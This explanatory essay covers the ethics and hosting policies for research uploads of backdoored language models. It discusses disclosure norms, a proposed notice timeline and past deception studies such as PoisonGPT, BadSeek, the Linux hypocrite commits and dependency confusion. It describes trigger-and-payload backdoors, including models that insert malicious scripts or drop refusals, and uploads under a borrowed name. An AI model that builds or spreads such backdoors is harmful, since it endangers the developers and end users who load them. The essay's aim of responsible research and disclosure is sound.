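Suppose a researcher trains a coding model that adds a script from the researcher's own website whenever a request contains a rare phrase. The researcher publishes the model under their own name, with "backdoored" in the title and the trigger and payload at the top of the description. The equivalent on PyPI and npm is a package that installs the model and has the same title and warning.

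| Service | Is the model allowed? | What decides it | If the operator objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably | No research exception, so staff interpret the ban on malicious code | A request for changes, a lower ranking or removal; the author can complain |
| GitHub | Almost certainly | The policy welcomes dual-use research | Usually a login wall first; the author can appeal |
| PyPI | No | The ban extends to research malware | Permanent removal |
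| npm | Probably not | GitHub's welcome for research doesn't extend to npm | The research policy gives no separate process for npm |

If the payload were a harmless phrase, Hugging Face would have little reason to object. PyPI's ban on malware would no longer clearly apply either, since a phrase doesn't damage anything. But PyPI also bans techniques that "hide or mask functionality". It presumably wrote that rule for scrambled code, though a backdoor is hidden functionality by definition. The author could reply that the backdoor isn't hidden because the description discloses it.

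Uploading a model under someone else's name would affect whether hosts allow it much more than giving it a milder payload would. PyPI explicitly bans impersonation, and Hugging Face has already disabled PoisonGPT's page as deceptive. GitHub bans "intentionally deceptive information" that is likely to harm the public interest. Even the most permissive of the four hosts has a rule it could use against an impersonating upload.

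### Archive or installer?

GitHub and PyPI can take opposite positions because people mostly use them for different things. GitHub itself takes both, welcoming research on its main site and discouraging it on npm. A researcher can publish a malicious package's source code on GitHub for people to read without putting it on npm, where programs would install it. This division isn't perfect, since programmers can also install software directly from GitHub.

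A Hugging Face repository can serve as both an archive and an installation source. It can keep the weights of a published experiment available for years, and any program can load those weights by name. This raises the question of whether Hugging Face should follow the rule for archives or the rule for installation sources.

PyPI's rule has a good argument behind it. Someone who downloads exploit code from GitHub usually wants to test or attack another system, and the code won't harm them unless they run it carelessly. A backdoored model can harm the people who use it, or their customers, so the downloader may well be the victim. A disclaimer therefore needs to be more effective on Hugging Face than on GitHub.

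But a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce fairly. Hugging Face can't reliably detect backdoors, so the ban would mostly catch researchers who disclose them. Attackers would carry on as before, while researchers would have a reason to label their models more vaguely to keep them online. Honest researchers could also move to hubs with less scanning or to their own websites. Their colleagues would lose shared test models, with very little added protection for other users.

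The better approach is to follow GitHub's rule about what may exist on the site and something closer to PyPI's rule about what programs can load automatically, because a malicious model poses little danger unless someone loads it. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024), a security researcher who has attacked companies with their permission, worries less about malicious models existing than about site features that make them usable in an attack, above all the ease of creating a misleading organisation name.

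Some models need custom code to run, and Hugging Face's software won't execute that code unless the developer sets an option called trust_remote_code. The company could add a "backdoored" tag for research models and block them from loading until the developer sets a similar option. Researchers would add one short instruction to their scripts. A developer who picked the model by mistake would get an error message saying that it was backdoored.

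This wouldn't protect everyone. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 developer discussions about running custom code and found that many people misunderstood what the existing option did. Some would no doubt switch on the new one just to get rid of an error. The tag would also disappear if someone copied the weights without it, and other companies' software might ignore it. But unlike today's warnings, the tag would reach programs that never open a model card.

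Hugging Face wouldn't need the same precautions for every payload. A model that recites the golden ratio could keep its tag and load normally. One that inserts malicious code or drops its refusals should require the extra step, and perhaps a login. Authors would have to declare the payload, as researchers who label their models already do. Anyone who hid a payload would break the rule against deception, and Hugging Face could remove the model without deciding whether research backdoors are malicious code.

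## Do the disclosure rules of software security fit backdoored weights?

Hubs' published rules don't make clear whether a researcher should warn anyone before uploading a backdoored model. In software security, people who find a flaw customarily tell whoever can fix it, allow some time for the fix, and then publish what they found. This custom works well for faults in a hub's own systems, but it works badly for the broader problem that anyone can alter a model's weights and hardly anyone can detect the change, because no company can fix that in 90 days.

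### From private report to public warning

Security researchers call this practice coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, publishes a detailed handbook called the *CVD Guide*. Two international standards for software companies also apply. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving vulnerability reports and publishing warnings, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers handling the reports internally. CERT/CC adapted ISO/IEC 30111 into six steps, from discovering a vulnerability to deploying the fix.

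Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made picture lets an attacker take over a photo app. The researcher tells the app's maker privately, because a public report would reach attackers before a fix existed. The maker checks that the report is right, decides how urgent it is, then writes and tests a fix. The public then hears about the flaw and the fix together, so people can act on the news. Finally, users install the update. CERT/CC counts this step as part of the process, which makes sense because an update protects only the people who install it.

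If a researcher can't reach the maker, or if several companies share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can take the report and pass it on. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* reduces the process to asking "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" until no actions or people remain.

### The argument over deadlines

A company that hears about a flaw privately can ignore it, so advocates of full disclosure argued that researchers should publish all the details immediately. Attackers might already know about the flaw, and publication would let users protect themselves, if only by switching the program off. The embarrassment would also force the company to act.

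Opponents replied that most users can do little without a fix, while attackers can move quickly. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that attacks on more than half of widely exploited flaws began within a day of disclosure.

Deadlines are the usual compromise. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, gives the company 90 days and then publishes, whether or not the flaw is fixed. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously spent over a decade letting companies set the timing. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws, so delaying publication wasn't necessarily safe.

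If the company releases a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it. A company that has nearly finished a fix can get 14 extra days, but the details still come out by day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company has seven days instead of 90. If the company says it won't fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes the details straight away.

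By July 2025, only 95 of 2,131 reports with a 90-day deadline had become public without a fix. Project Zero also says that one company began responding 40% faster. It chose that example itself, but the overall record is strong evidence that most companies can meet a deadline.

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the company and product affected by a flaw within about a week of reporting it, without giving the details. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for the team, was worried about fixes being delayed between companies. For example, a chip maker may send a fix to a phone maker, but the phone's owner is still exposed until the update reaches the phone.

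Even with these rules, fixes for ordinary software often lag behind reports. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws that were still unfixed after their deadlines, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The oldest had been reported on 17 March.

### Who would get the report?

It is obvious whom to tell about the photo app, but a backdoored model could be reported to several parties, each of which can handle only part of the problem.

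BadSeek, the coding model that adds a malicious script to web pages, is a modified version of a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has nothing to repair, and it can't stop people from altering their copies of the weights it gave away. It could publish fingerprints of the genuine files so that users could detect an altered file passed off as the original, but BadSeek's page already says that it is a modified model.

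The hub can do more, from labelling one repository to changing how names and warnings work across the site. But it can't control copies elsewhere, so hosting companies and the volunteers who compress models matter too. Users are most at risk, and a researcher can usually reach them only through the model's page. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends in *Securing AI* that people who disclose flaws in machine learning systems put more effort into informing users, not just vendors. Informing users seems even more important when anyone can download the weights.

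Some of these people won't be ready for a report. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes new vendors who go through something like the stages of grief when an outsider reports a flaw. It adds that companies often build AI models into their products as components they can't easily examine. A volunteer who compresses models at home is even less likely to have a procedure for security reports.

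CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners advise suppliers to set up a disclosure programme with clear instructions for researchers on reporting problems. According to CPO Magazine, their guidance also covers using government teams and outside intermediaries. This help could suit a small hosting company that can't afford a security team.

CERT/CC notes that every recipient of a report may have to check it independently. Checking a report of a backdoor takes a minute with the trigger and may be impossible without it, so a private notice should always include the trigger, even if the researcher wants to withhold it from the public for a while.

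Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, partly because wider sharing makes leaks more likely. A researcher planning to upload a backdoored model has much less reason to worry about leaks, because someone who hears about the plan has nothing to exploit until the weights are public. Telling the hub, the original developer and a few hosting companies takes a few emails, though it may make the release less of a surprise.

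### Faults that somebody can fix

Coordinated disclosure fits almost perfectly when research on backdoored models uncovers a specific fault. For example, Hugging Face could improve its scanner after ReversingLabs' report, and Google could start checking for the abandoned account names that researchers had reused.

The look-alike account name used for PoisonGPT also exposed a fault of this sort, but Mithril gave the hub no notice, so the hub could not fix it first. Ninety days would have been a reasonable deadline for the hub to add a check on names. A much shorter deadline may be justified today, because scammers already use misleading names on the site, and Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are exploiting a flaw.

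The disclosure custom also fits, with some changes, when a researcher finds someone else's hidden backdoor in a popular model. The researcher should tell the hub first, in private, because the uploader may be the attacker, and a warning would give them time to move the model to another account. The uploader may instead have innocently built on a poisoned model, but the researcher often can't tell which.

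The timing should differ from Project Zero's, though. Project Zero allows 30 days between a fix and publication so that users can install the update. When a hub disables a backdoored model, copies that people have already downloaded don't change. People will keep using those copies until somebody tells them to stop, so the warning should come out as soon as the hub disables the model.

The warning should normally include the trigger, so that users can test their copies. If the trigger would let a stranger switch off a company chatbot's refusals, the researcher could publish the model's name and fingerprints first and hold back the trigger for a few weeks.

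### A weakness that nobody can fix

Most research backdoors demonstrate that people can alter a model's weights and that current methods can't reliably detect the change, rather than exposing a particular fault in a hub. A researcher could report this weakness to Hugging Face, wait 90 days, and find it still there.

People who write about AI disclosure have noticed that flaws in AI systems are hard to fix. CERT/CC observes that it isn't always clear what "fixing" such a flaw would mean. CSET expects machine learning patches to be expensive and often partial, and wants disclosures to emphasise other ways of reducing the harm. Lent and colleagues note that a developer may have to retrain a model at great cost, whereas a programmer fixing ordinary software could change a few lines of code.

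These points apply best to an expensive model that a company can't easily replace. A research backdoor is usually easy to deal with in any one model, because the user can delete the model and download a clean one, but it's hard to know which models to delete. Retraining BadSeek wouldn't help someone who unknowingly has a different backdoored model.

The reasons for secrecy are weak here. Attackers already know that backdoors are possible, because researchers have published the methods for years. Delaying publication wouldn't help the hub, because it has no fix to finish. When a company won't fix a flaw, Project Zero's rule is to publish at once. It made that rule mainly to encourage companies to assess reports carefully, but immediate publication makes sense for this weakness too.

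Disclosing a problem without a fix can still help people. Lent and colleagues give the example of LAION-5B, a large collection of images for training AI models, in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. Its owners took it offline, but this did not change the models already trained on it. Their developers had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk, which they could do only because the problem was public.

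*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes researchers who attack machine learning systems as working under a "zero notification paradigm", meaning they publish without warning the people who make or use the algorithm. This is easy to defend for a general weakness, but much harder when the paper shows how to get past a particular hub's scanner, because the hub could have fixed the scanner before publication.

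Advance notice to a hub is useful even when a fix is impossible, and the hub needs less than 90 days to act on it. A hub that knows a backdoored model is coming can tell its moderators, so that they don't mistake it for an attack or overlook a real complaint. It can record the files' fingerprints to look for exact copies, although compressed copies will have different fingerprints. It can also ask for a clearer warning before the public can download the model.

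The hub may object by refusing the upload, asking for secrecy or involving its lawyers. A refusal to host the model doesn't stop the researcher from publishing a paper about the weakness, unless they have signed away that right. That is a good reason not to report a general weakness through a programme that demands confidentiality.

### Reporting a flaw or releasing a specimen

Coordinated disclosure was designed for reporting dangers that already exist. It gives much less guidance about uploading a backdoored model, which creates a new danger, even if a small and well-labelled one.

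The closest thing in software security to a working backdoored model is proof-of-concept code, a small program that shows a flaw is real. Project Zero publishes such code. Its two main arguments are that defenders can use the code to check fixes and recognise attacks, and that attackers can rarely use it as it stands, because it usually covers only one part of an attack and building the rest would take much more work.

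The argument about defenders applies well to backdoored weights, since people who build detectors need backdoored models to test them on. The argument about attackers applies only partly. A backdoored model is finished and will run as soon as someone loads it, but an attacker still has to get a victim to use it, which may be the hardest part. Unlike a labelled upload, an impersonating one helps with that, so it is closer to publishing a complete attack than a proof of concept.

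CSET goes further than Project Zero and recommends giving priority to proof-of-concept exploits for machine learning. It argues that defenders often can't tell whether their system is vulnerable without trying an attack on it. It also considers these exploits less dangerous than ordinary ones because they tend to fail outside the laboratory, for example when the lighting changes.

That second reason doesn't apply well to backdoors. Changes in lighting can ruin an attack on a camera, but a good backdoor works nearly every time someone types the trigger. The recommendation therefore supports publishing weights less strongly than it first seems. Its other reason still applies to some extent, although a defender testing a detector needs a suitable model, which doesn't necessarily have to carry a dangerous payload.

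Deadlines also work differently for a backdoored model. When 90 days pass without an answer, the custom lets researchers publish what they know, but it doesn't let them upload a model to somebody else's website. If a hub's published rules already allow labelled research models, the researcher can go ahead without a reply. If the rules forbid the upload, the lack of a reply doesn't permit it.

A mistake in a report is also easier to fix than one in released weights. Kruger corrected his false claims about Jane Street's models by editing a post, but a researcher who finds that a trigger is far too common can't edit the copies people have already downloaded. It therefore makes sense to publish the report first and release the weights after other people have had a chance to spot problems, and some of them will find the report is enough.

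### What language-security researchers do in practice

Lent and colleagues studied how often researchers follow these customs. They searched a large archive for terms such as "backdoor" and "adversarial", and read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology published between 2019 and 2024. For each paper, they recorded whether it discussed ethics or misuse, whether the researchers had released their code, and whether the researchers said they had warned anyone before publishing.

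None of the 80 papers said so. Forty-one didn't discuss ethics. About 37% mentioned that criminals might misuse the work, and papers on backdoors did this more often than papers on other attacks. Some researchers wrote that their work carried no risk, usually because they were proposing a defence. Others pointed out that attackers could study a defence to get around it.

The zero is less damning than it looks. The study measured only what researchers wrote, and some may have sent a warning without mentioning it. More importantly, many of the papers attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, or old ones such as Google's BERT. Lent and colleagues think BERT is still a candidate for coordinated disclosure because many people use it. But a researcher who plants a backdoor in their own copy of BERT has usually not found a flaw that Google could fix.

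The 41 papers that don't mention ethics are harder to excuse. A paragraph on who could be harmed takes an afternoon to write, and writing one for a backdoored model would force the researchers to think about labels, payloads and copies before uploading it. The study covers only peer-reviewed papers and raises the concern that the situation is worse elsewhere. Many of the uploads to Hugging Face had no associated peer-reviewed paper.

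The researchers also found that 36% of the papers had no usable public code. They count this as a failure too, because defenders are short of time and benefit from working examples, while attackers will make the effort to rebuild an attack. Lent and colleagues want researchers to plan for harm from the start, release code when appropriate, and explain their reasons when they don't.

They recommend contacting the relevant parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For freely available models, they suggest a best-effort attempt to tell the developer or the hosting platform. They admit that this gets difficult when a team tests dozens of models, because personal correspondence is harder to scale than experiments.

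The disclosure rules of software security worked well for a 2024 paper by Carlini and others, who reported a flaw to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk. The flaw was in a service that one company controlled, so it was clear whom to tell, and that company could act on the report. Most research on backdoored weights lacks these advantages.

### Where to send a report about AI

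Researchers who want to report a backdoored model may have no one to notify. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) sorted vendors by how their policies treat AI flaws. Only 16% specified which AI problems people could report, while 39% either rejected reports of AI flaws or had no way to receive them. The other 44% didn't mention AI. These were often companies that build applications on AI models, and such companies are among the most likely to use a backdoored model unknowingly.

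The big laboratories have better reporting channels, but they attach conditions. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In the most dangerous cases, which involve weapons of mass destruction, a researcher has to be accepted into a programme, sign a confidentiality agreement, and get permission before telling anyone else. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests new models for several developers, and says that even with those contacts, the laboratories set their own timetables and don't promise to act. Secrecy is understandable for instructions on making weapons, but it would be a poor condition to put on a general warning about altered weights.

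Several groups have proposed disclosure rules better suited to AI. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose coordinated disclosure for machine learning models, with a public register of flaws. The register would resemble CVE, the numbering system that gives each software security flaw a shared name. At the time, they could point to only two CVE entries for machine learning systems.

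A register like this could help with backdoored models because an entry number can be passed on to more copies of a model than its description is. If BadSeek had an entry, a hosting company could look it up, and someone who made a compressed copy could include the number on the new page. The register would only help people who checked it, and someone who made a derivative might not know that the number applied.

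Longpre and others took up the broader problem in a 2025 paper that grew out of a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the workshop's participants called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and better ways to share these reports. In 2026, some of the same researchers built a tool for this.

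*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 questions. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw, so anyone who wanted to warn several companies had to fill in several forms.

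With FLARE-AI, the reporter fills in one form with six required questions and chooses who receives it. Possible recipients include AI developers, government agencies, public databases of AI incidents, and CERT/CC, which can bring in other affected companies and issue CVE numbers. The tool doesn't keep the report, and the reporter can also download it and send it personally.

Hugging Face collaborated on FLARE-AI, and one of its employees, Avijit Ghosh, is a lead author of that paper and co-wrote the 2024 proposal. This is encouraging, because a hub that helped design a reporting system has less excuse for ignoring a report. But Hugging Face still doesn't seem to have a rule on research backdoors.

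The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A newly trained backdoor with a harmful payload would have caused no harm yet and would not involve such material, but a malicious person could use it, so it would presumably count as a vulnerability. The form can therefore be used to report a backdoor, though it wasn't designed for that. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread from one model to another through further training, which is how a backdoor gets into a derivative.

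In their survey, people who receive reports also said it is critical to know whether the reporter has gone public or soon will. Among the existing forms, only CERT/CC's and one of Google's include this question. A researcher with a publication date in mind should put it in the first line of the message, whether or not the form has a field for it.

### A timeline for a planned upload

In a hypothetical case, a researcher has trained a small coding model that adds a harmless comment to a web page whenever the request contains a rare phrase. They want to publish the weights on a hub with a clear warning label, together with a paper. During testing, they notice that the hub's copying tool drops the label from every copy.

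The researcher should treat these separately. The hub can fix the fault in the copying tool, so the researcher should report it privately with a 90-day deadline. The report should explain how to reproduce the fault with a clean model, so that the hub's staff can check it without handling a backdoor.

The planned upload needs a notice rather than a deadline. Thirty days should be enough, which is less than Lent and colleagues recommend, because the hub only has to prepare for the model and doesn't have to repair anything. The notice should give:

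- the planned date, the account and the exact name of the repository
- the original model, the trigger and the payload, with one prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't
- the fingerprints of the files and a draft of the model card
- how often ordinary prompts set off the backdoor in the researcher's tests
- someone the hub can reach on the day of the upload and for some weeks afterwards
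- a request to leave the warning on the page if the hub ever removes the weights

| Day | What the researcher does | What the hub can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports the copying fault privately to the security team and states the 90-day deadline | Confirm the fault and start on a fix |
| 14 | If nobody has replied, sends the report again and asks CERT/CC for help | Name a contact |
| 60 | Sends the notice of the planned upload to the hub, the original model's developer and companies likely to host copies | Test the trigger, comment on the draft card or object |
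| 75 | Changes the label or the payload in response to comments | Brief moderators and record the fingerprints |
| 90 | Publishes the paper, and uploads the labelled model if the hub's rules allow it | Check that the page matches the notice |
| 90 to 120 | Answers questions, looks for copies and asks their owners to add the warning | Label or disable copies that have lost it |

Under Project Zero's rules, the date for publishing details of the copying fault would depend on how the hub responds. If the hub fixed the fault on day 50, the details would come out on day 80, and if it fixed the fault on day 85, they would come out on day 115. If it promised a fix within the 14-day extension and delivered it on day 100, they would come out on day 120. If it neither fixed the fault nor promised to, they would come out on day 90.

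The paper about the model doesn't have to wait for any of this, as long as it leaves out the copying fault. If the copying tool is still broken on day 90, the researcher should publish the paper on time but hold back the weights until the tool works, because the hub would otherwise produce unlabelled copies of the backdoored model. If the hub refuses to host the model, the paper can still appear on day 90, but the researcher should keep the weights off that hub.

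## When does an upload become an experiment on people who did not agree to it?

Some researchers want to test whether a hub's moderators or users would detect a disguised backdoored model. Warning the hub or labeling the model would defeat the test, so the researchers have to leave at least some of these people uninformed.

An upload can be an experiment on strangers or simply something to study. One way to tell is to ask whether the findings would change if no stranger ever downloaded the model. BadSeek would still add its script to web pages, and a detector would get the same score on BackdoorLLM's models. But a study of whether developers mistake one account name for another has no findings until some developers make the mistake. Those developers are its subjects, whether or not the researcher calls them that. In a study of how long a hub takes to remove a fake, the subjects are the moderators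 who spend working hours on it.

Mithril uploaded PoisonGPT under a near copy of EleutherAI's name. Like an experiment on people who had not agreed to it, the upload exposed strangers to a disguised model, but Mithril measured almost nothing about how they reacted. Researchers who tried similar things on the Linux kernel and on package registries left much better records.

### Flawed patches for Linux

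The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can email a proposed change, or patch, to the developers who maintain it. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches under invented names that looked like small repairs but hid security flaws. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" and wanted to show that an attacker could get flaws into the kernel with them.

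destinyland, in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quotes a count by the news site LWN. The researchers sent five patches from two accounts. One was a genuine repair that they sent from the wrong account by mistake, and they botched one of the planned flaws, so that patch was valid too. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers rejected all three, although not always because of the bugs. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) gives a matching account of the four deliberate patches and confirms that none got past review.

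According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers went to the university's ethics board only after reviewers of their paper advised them to, and the board ruled that the study did not involve human subjects.

This ruling is understandable but harder to defend. American research rules count a living person as a human subject if a researcher obtains data about them by interacting with them, or obtains identifiable private information about them. A board could reason that the study was about a review process rather than any particular reviewer. But the researchers learned about the process by writing to people under false names and watching what they did.

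The row broke out in April 2021 over a different patch, a poor one that another developer at the university had based on an experimental bug-finding program. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, took it for another experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote, as Edge reported in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (2021). He told maintainers to reject patches from the university's email addresses by default and prepared to undo 190 earlier patches, with 68 more to check by hand. In their *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), Heimdahl and Terveen, who ran the computer science department, acknowledged the ban and suspended the research.

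Within days it was clear that the April patch was merely bad. But by then nobody could be sure about the university's older contributions, so volunteers and Linux's advisory board went back through them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the board reviewed 435 accepted changes and found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing. Most of the others no longer mattered, or somebody else had already fixed them.

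Three flawed patches that nobody accepted led to 435 reviews. The maintainers created some of that work by overreacting, since the deliberately flawed patches hadn't come from university addresses. But people who have just learned they were deceived tend to overreact, and a researcher planning a deception should expect that.

The researchers at first defended their work by saying that no user was affected, which was apparently true but didn't answer the maintainers' complaint. They later withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. In their apology, quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, they admitted that experimenting on the kernel's developers had been "hurtful" and regretted wasting reviewers' effort without permission.

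The advisory board recommended writing down good practice for researchers, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*. Under the Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines*, research on public code and public mailing lists is now welcome, but researchers need explicit agreement from each developer they experiment on. According to the guidelines, developers have consented to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones.

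A hub's moderators are in a similar position to Linux's maintainers. They have agreed to deal with uploads from strangers, including criminals, so a fake attack imposes less on them than it did on the maintainers, but it still takes time away from handling real attacks.

### Packages that reported back

The security researcher Alex Birsan ran a much larger experiment, with better permission. Many companies build their programs from both public packages and private ones they wrote themselves. When a public and a private package have the same name, some installation tools take the one with the higher version number. Using this technique, called dependency confusion, Birsan published packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems under the names of companies' private packages, and the companies' computers installed them automatically.

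Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* lists Microsoft, Uber, Tesla, Yelp and Shopify among those affected. Birsan's code sent back the computer's username, current folder and internet address, enough to prove that it had run and work out whom to tell. The companies paid more than $130,000 in bounties, including some of $30,000 or more.

Birsan wrote that every targeted organisation had given permission to test its security, through either a public bug bounty programme or a private agreement. This is a far better defence than the Minnesota researchers had, but it doesn't cover everyone. A bounty programme invites testing under written rules, so a tester who relies on one needs to know that its rules allow running code inside the company's network. The companies that paid afterwards evidently didn't object, but payment doesn't show that they had agreed beforehand.

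The registries had a stake too. Birsan published more than 200 packages, each in at least 100 versions, and a company's bounty programme can't give permission on behalf of PyPI or npm, whose rules allow little or no such testing. It also can't give permission on behalf of other companies. If another firm had happened to use the same private package name, its computers would have run Birsan's code without its consent, though Sonatype reports no such case.

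Birsan used a real name and put research disclaimers on the package pages and in the code, which helped investigators. Sonatype's scanners flagged the packages as malware in 2020, and when the company got in touch, Birsan explained the project and the planned disclosure. The disclaimers did not warn the people whose computers installed the packages, because installation was automatic and nobody read the page first.

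PortSwigger's *Tactic gathers pace as malicious packages proliferate* reports that the first copycat packages appeared within 48 hours of Birsan's announcement, and more than 5,000 rogue packages in less than a month. Sonatype's *PyPI Flooded With 1,275 Dependency Confusion Packages* (2022) attributes a similar number of packages to one pseudonymous user who wanted to teach people about the risk, so the two figures may overlap. Criminals also used the method to steal files containing password data and records of typed commands.

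The 1,275 packages in Sonatype's title came from one account on 23 January 2022 and made up 60% of everything published on PyPI that day. Each package collected a username, a computer name and an internet address. Sonatype thought they were probably another test, but found no disclaimer. PyPI's administrators removed them within an hour of hearing about them.

Birsan asked readers not to try this "without authorization" and is hardly to blame for those who ignored him, but the size of the reward probably attracted more attention than the request. Researchers who announce a successful experiment on unsuspecting people should expect others to copy the technique without getting permission, because that step takes the most time.

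### A package that refused to install

In *Revival Hijacking*, Protsenko tested whether people still install Python packages whose authors have deleted them. PyPI lets anyone register most deleted names, so an attacker could take over the name of a once-popular package. Protsenko found 91,752 deleted packages, 15,467 of them with at least a thousand past downloads, and re-registered 168 of the names from two accounts.

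Protsenko's packages did nothing except stop the installation with an error message that the original package was gone and a link to an article about the danger. In a little over a week, the packages had 32,036 downloads, an average of about 190 each. The five most popular accounted for a quarter of the total.

As on Hugging Face, many of these downloads presumably came from automated systems. The linked article got eight times as many visits as before, which is better evidence that humans were involved, but we can't tell from the experiment how many people would have run malicious code.

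Protsenko's experiment was about as gentle as one on strangers can be. Anyone who encountered the deception learned about it immediately from the package itself. Installing a deleted package would usually have failed anyway, so Protsenko mostly replaced an obscure error with a helpful one. Protsenko also contacted several popular projects that were at risk, and they fixed the problem.

PyPI still disabled both accounts, because it doesn't allow security research on the registry. The packages stayed available for a while afterward, and Protsenko used the delay to collect more figures. This is hard to reconcile with the article's own request that readers not repeat the experiment, to spare PyPI's support staff the extra work. PyPI had already made its objection clear, and each further day of data collection added to the burden on the people who had objected.

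### Test files among the malware

On Hugging Face, tests like these are mixed in with real attacks. In 2024, JFrog found about 100 model files there containing harmful code that runs when someone loads the file. It concluded that most were attempts by researchers or bounty hunters to show that they could run code. One only opened the calculator on a Mac.

JFrog calls these payloads "real" and "harmful", which is a stretch for the calculator, but others were more serious. Several files gave control of the computer to whoever ran a particular outside server. The page for one of them told visitors not to download it, and this warning, among other clues, led JFrog to infer that the authors might be researchers. JFrog objected that they had broken a basic principle of security research, "refraining from publishing real working exploits or malicious code".

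The principle is wrong when stated so broadly. Google's Project Zero routinely publishes working exploit code, and GitHub welcomes it. JFrog's narrower complaint is much stronger. Code that opens a calculator proves the same point as code that connects to a live server, without the risk of giving a stranger control of someone's machine. JFrog itself had uploaded a test model that Hugging Face's scanner missed, and according to JFrog's caption, the model card carried no warning.

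The account that told visitors not to download its file had also uploaded another model, which Hugging Face blocked after users complained. JFrog inferred from the complaints that these users were victims, but they may equally have inspected the file without running it. Either way, they had to deal with a file that looked exactly like an attack. If most harmful-looking files are tests, moderators and security companies spend most of their effort on their own colleagues' work, and may start to assume that the next suspicious file is a test too.

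### Two uploads under the Menlo Report

*The Menlo Report* (2012) is the closest thing computer security has to a general code of research ethics. Its working group, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, which guides medical and behavioural research, and added a fourth about law and the public interest. The department has since archived *The Menlo Report* without replacing it, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues point out, but conferences still refer researchers to it.

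The Menlo Report asks whether research could harm people, even if they aren't its subjects. Asking this would have avoided the argument over whether Linux's maintainers counted as subjects. It also means that publishing a labelled model needs some ethical thought, even though the researcher isn't testing anyone. The table applies the report's four principles to a backdoored model published under a borrowed name and to the same model published under the researcher's own name with a clear warning.

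| Principle | Impersonating upload | Labelled upload |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons: people take part by informed choice | Downloaders think they are getting another group's model, so they can neither agree nor refuse | People who read the label can choose; users of unlabelled copies can't |
| Beneficence: do no harm, and weigh risks against benefits | Useful only if the researcher measures how people react | Useful to people who build detectors, even if no stranger downloads it |
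| Justice: share burdens and benefits fairly | Hurried or inexperienced developers take the risk, and the researcher gets the paper or the publicity | Most of those who take the risk wanted the model; users of copies get the risk alone |
| Respect for law and public interest: check the law, be open, answer for the results | Depends on secrecy, at least for a time, and probably breaks the hub's rules | Open from the start, with a named person to complain to |

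The impersonating upload is easy to reject when its payload is severe, but harder to reject when the payload is harmless, such as a fixed phrase. With a harmless payload, nobody loses money or gets a wrong answer they might rely on, so the upload does fairly well on beneficence, but it still fails on respect for persons.

USENIX, which runs one of the leading security conferences, separates these two kinds of wrong in its 2025 ethics guidelines. One is tangible harm, such as financial loss. The other is a violation of someone's rights, such as studying people without their informed consent, even if nothing bad happens to them. People who judge actions by their consequences will care mostly about the harm, while others hold that deceiving people for your own purposes is wrong even if it turns out well.

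Research rules normally require consent but allow ethics boards to waive it under strict conditions. The same approach seems sensible for model hubs, since a ban on all deception would also forbid Protsenko's polite error message.

### Can anyone test an unsuspecting hub?

The best argument for deception is that some weaknesses only show up when nobody expects a test. If Hugging Face's moderators know that a disguised model is coming on Tuesday, catching it is little evidence that they would catch one in an ordinary week. Developers who have just signed a consent form about look-alike names will read names carefully. Attackers give no notice, so hub staff who have only faced announced tests may overestimate how safe their users are.

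Security researchers already accept some deception when telling people about a study would defeat its purpose. A honeypot, for example, is a computer set up to look vulnerable so that researchers can watch people break into it, and it would be useless if those people knew what it was. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) explains that researchers may justifiably go without consent if the risks are minimal, the study doesn't seriously violate anyone's rights and the public interest is substantial. But unlike a honeypot, which mostly deceives people who are attacking it, a disguised model deceives people who wanted a chatbot.

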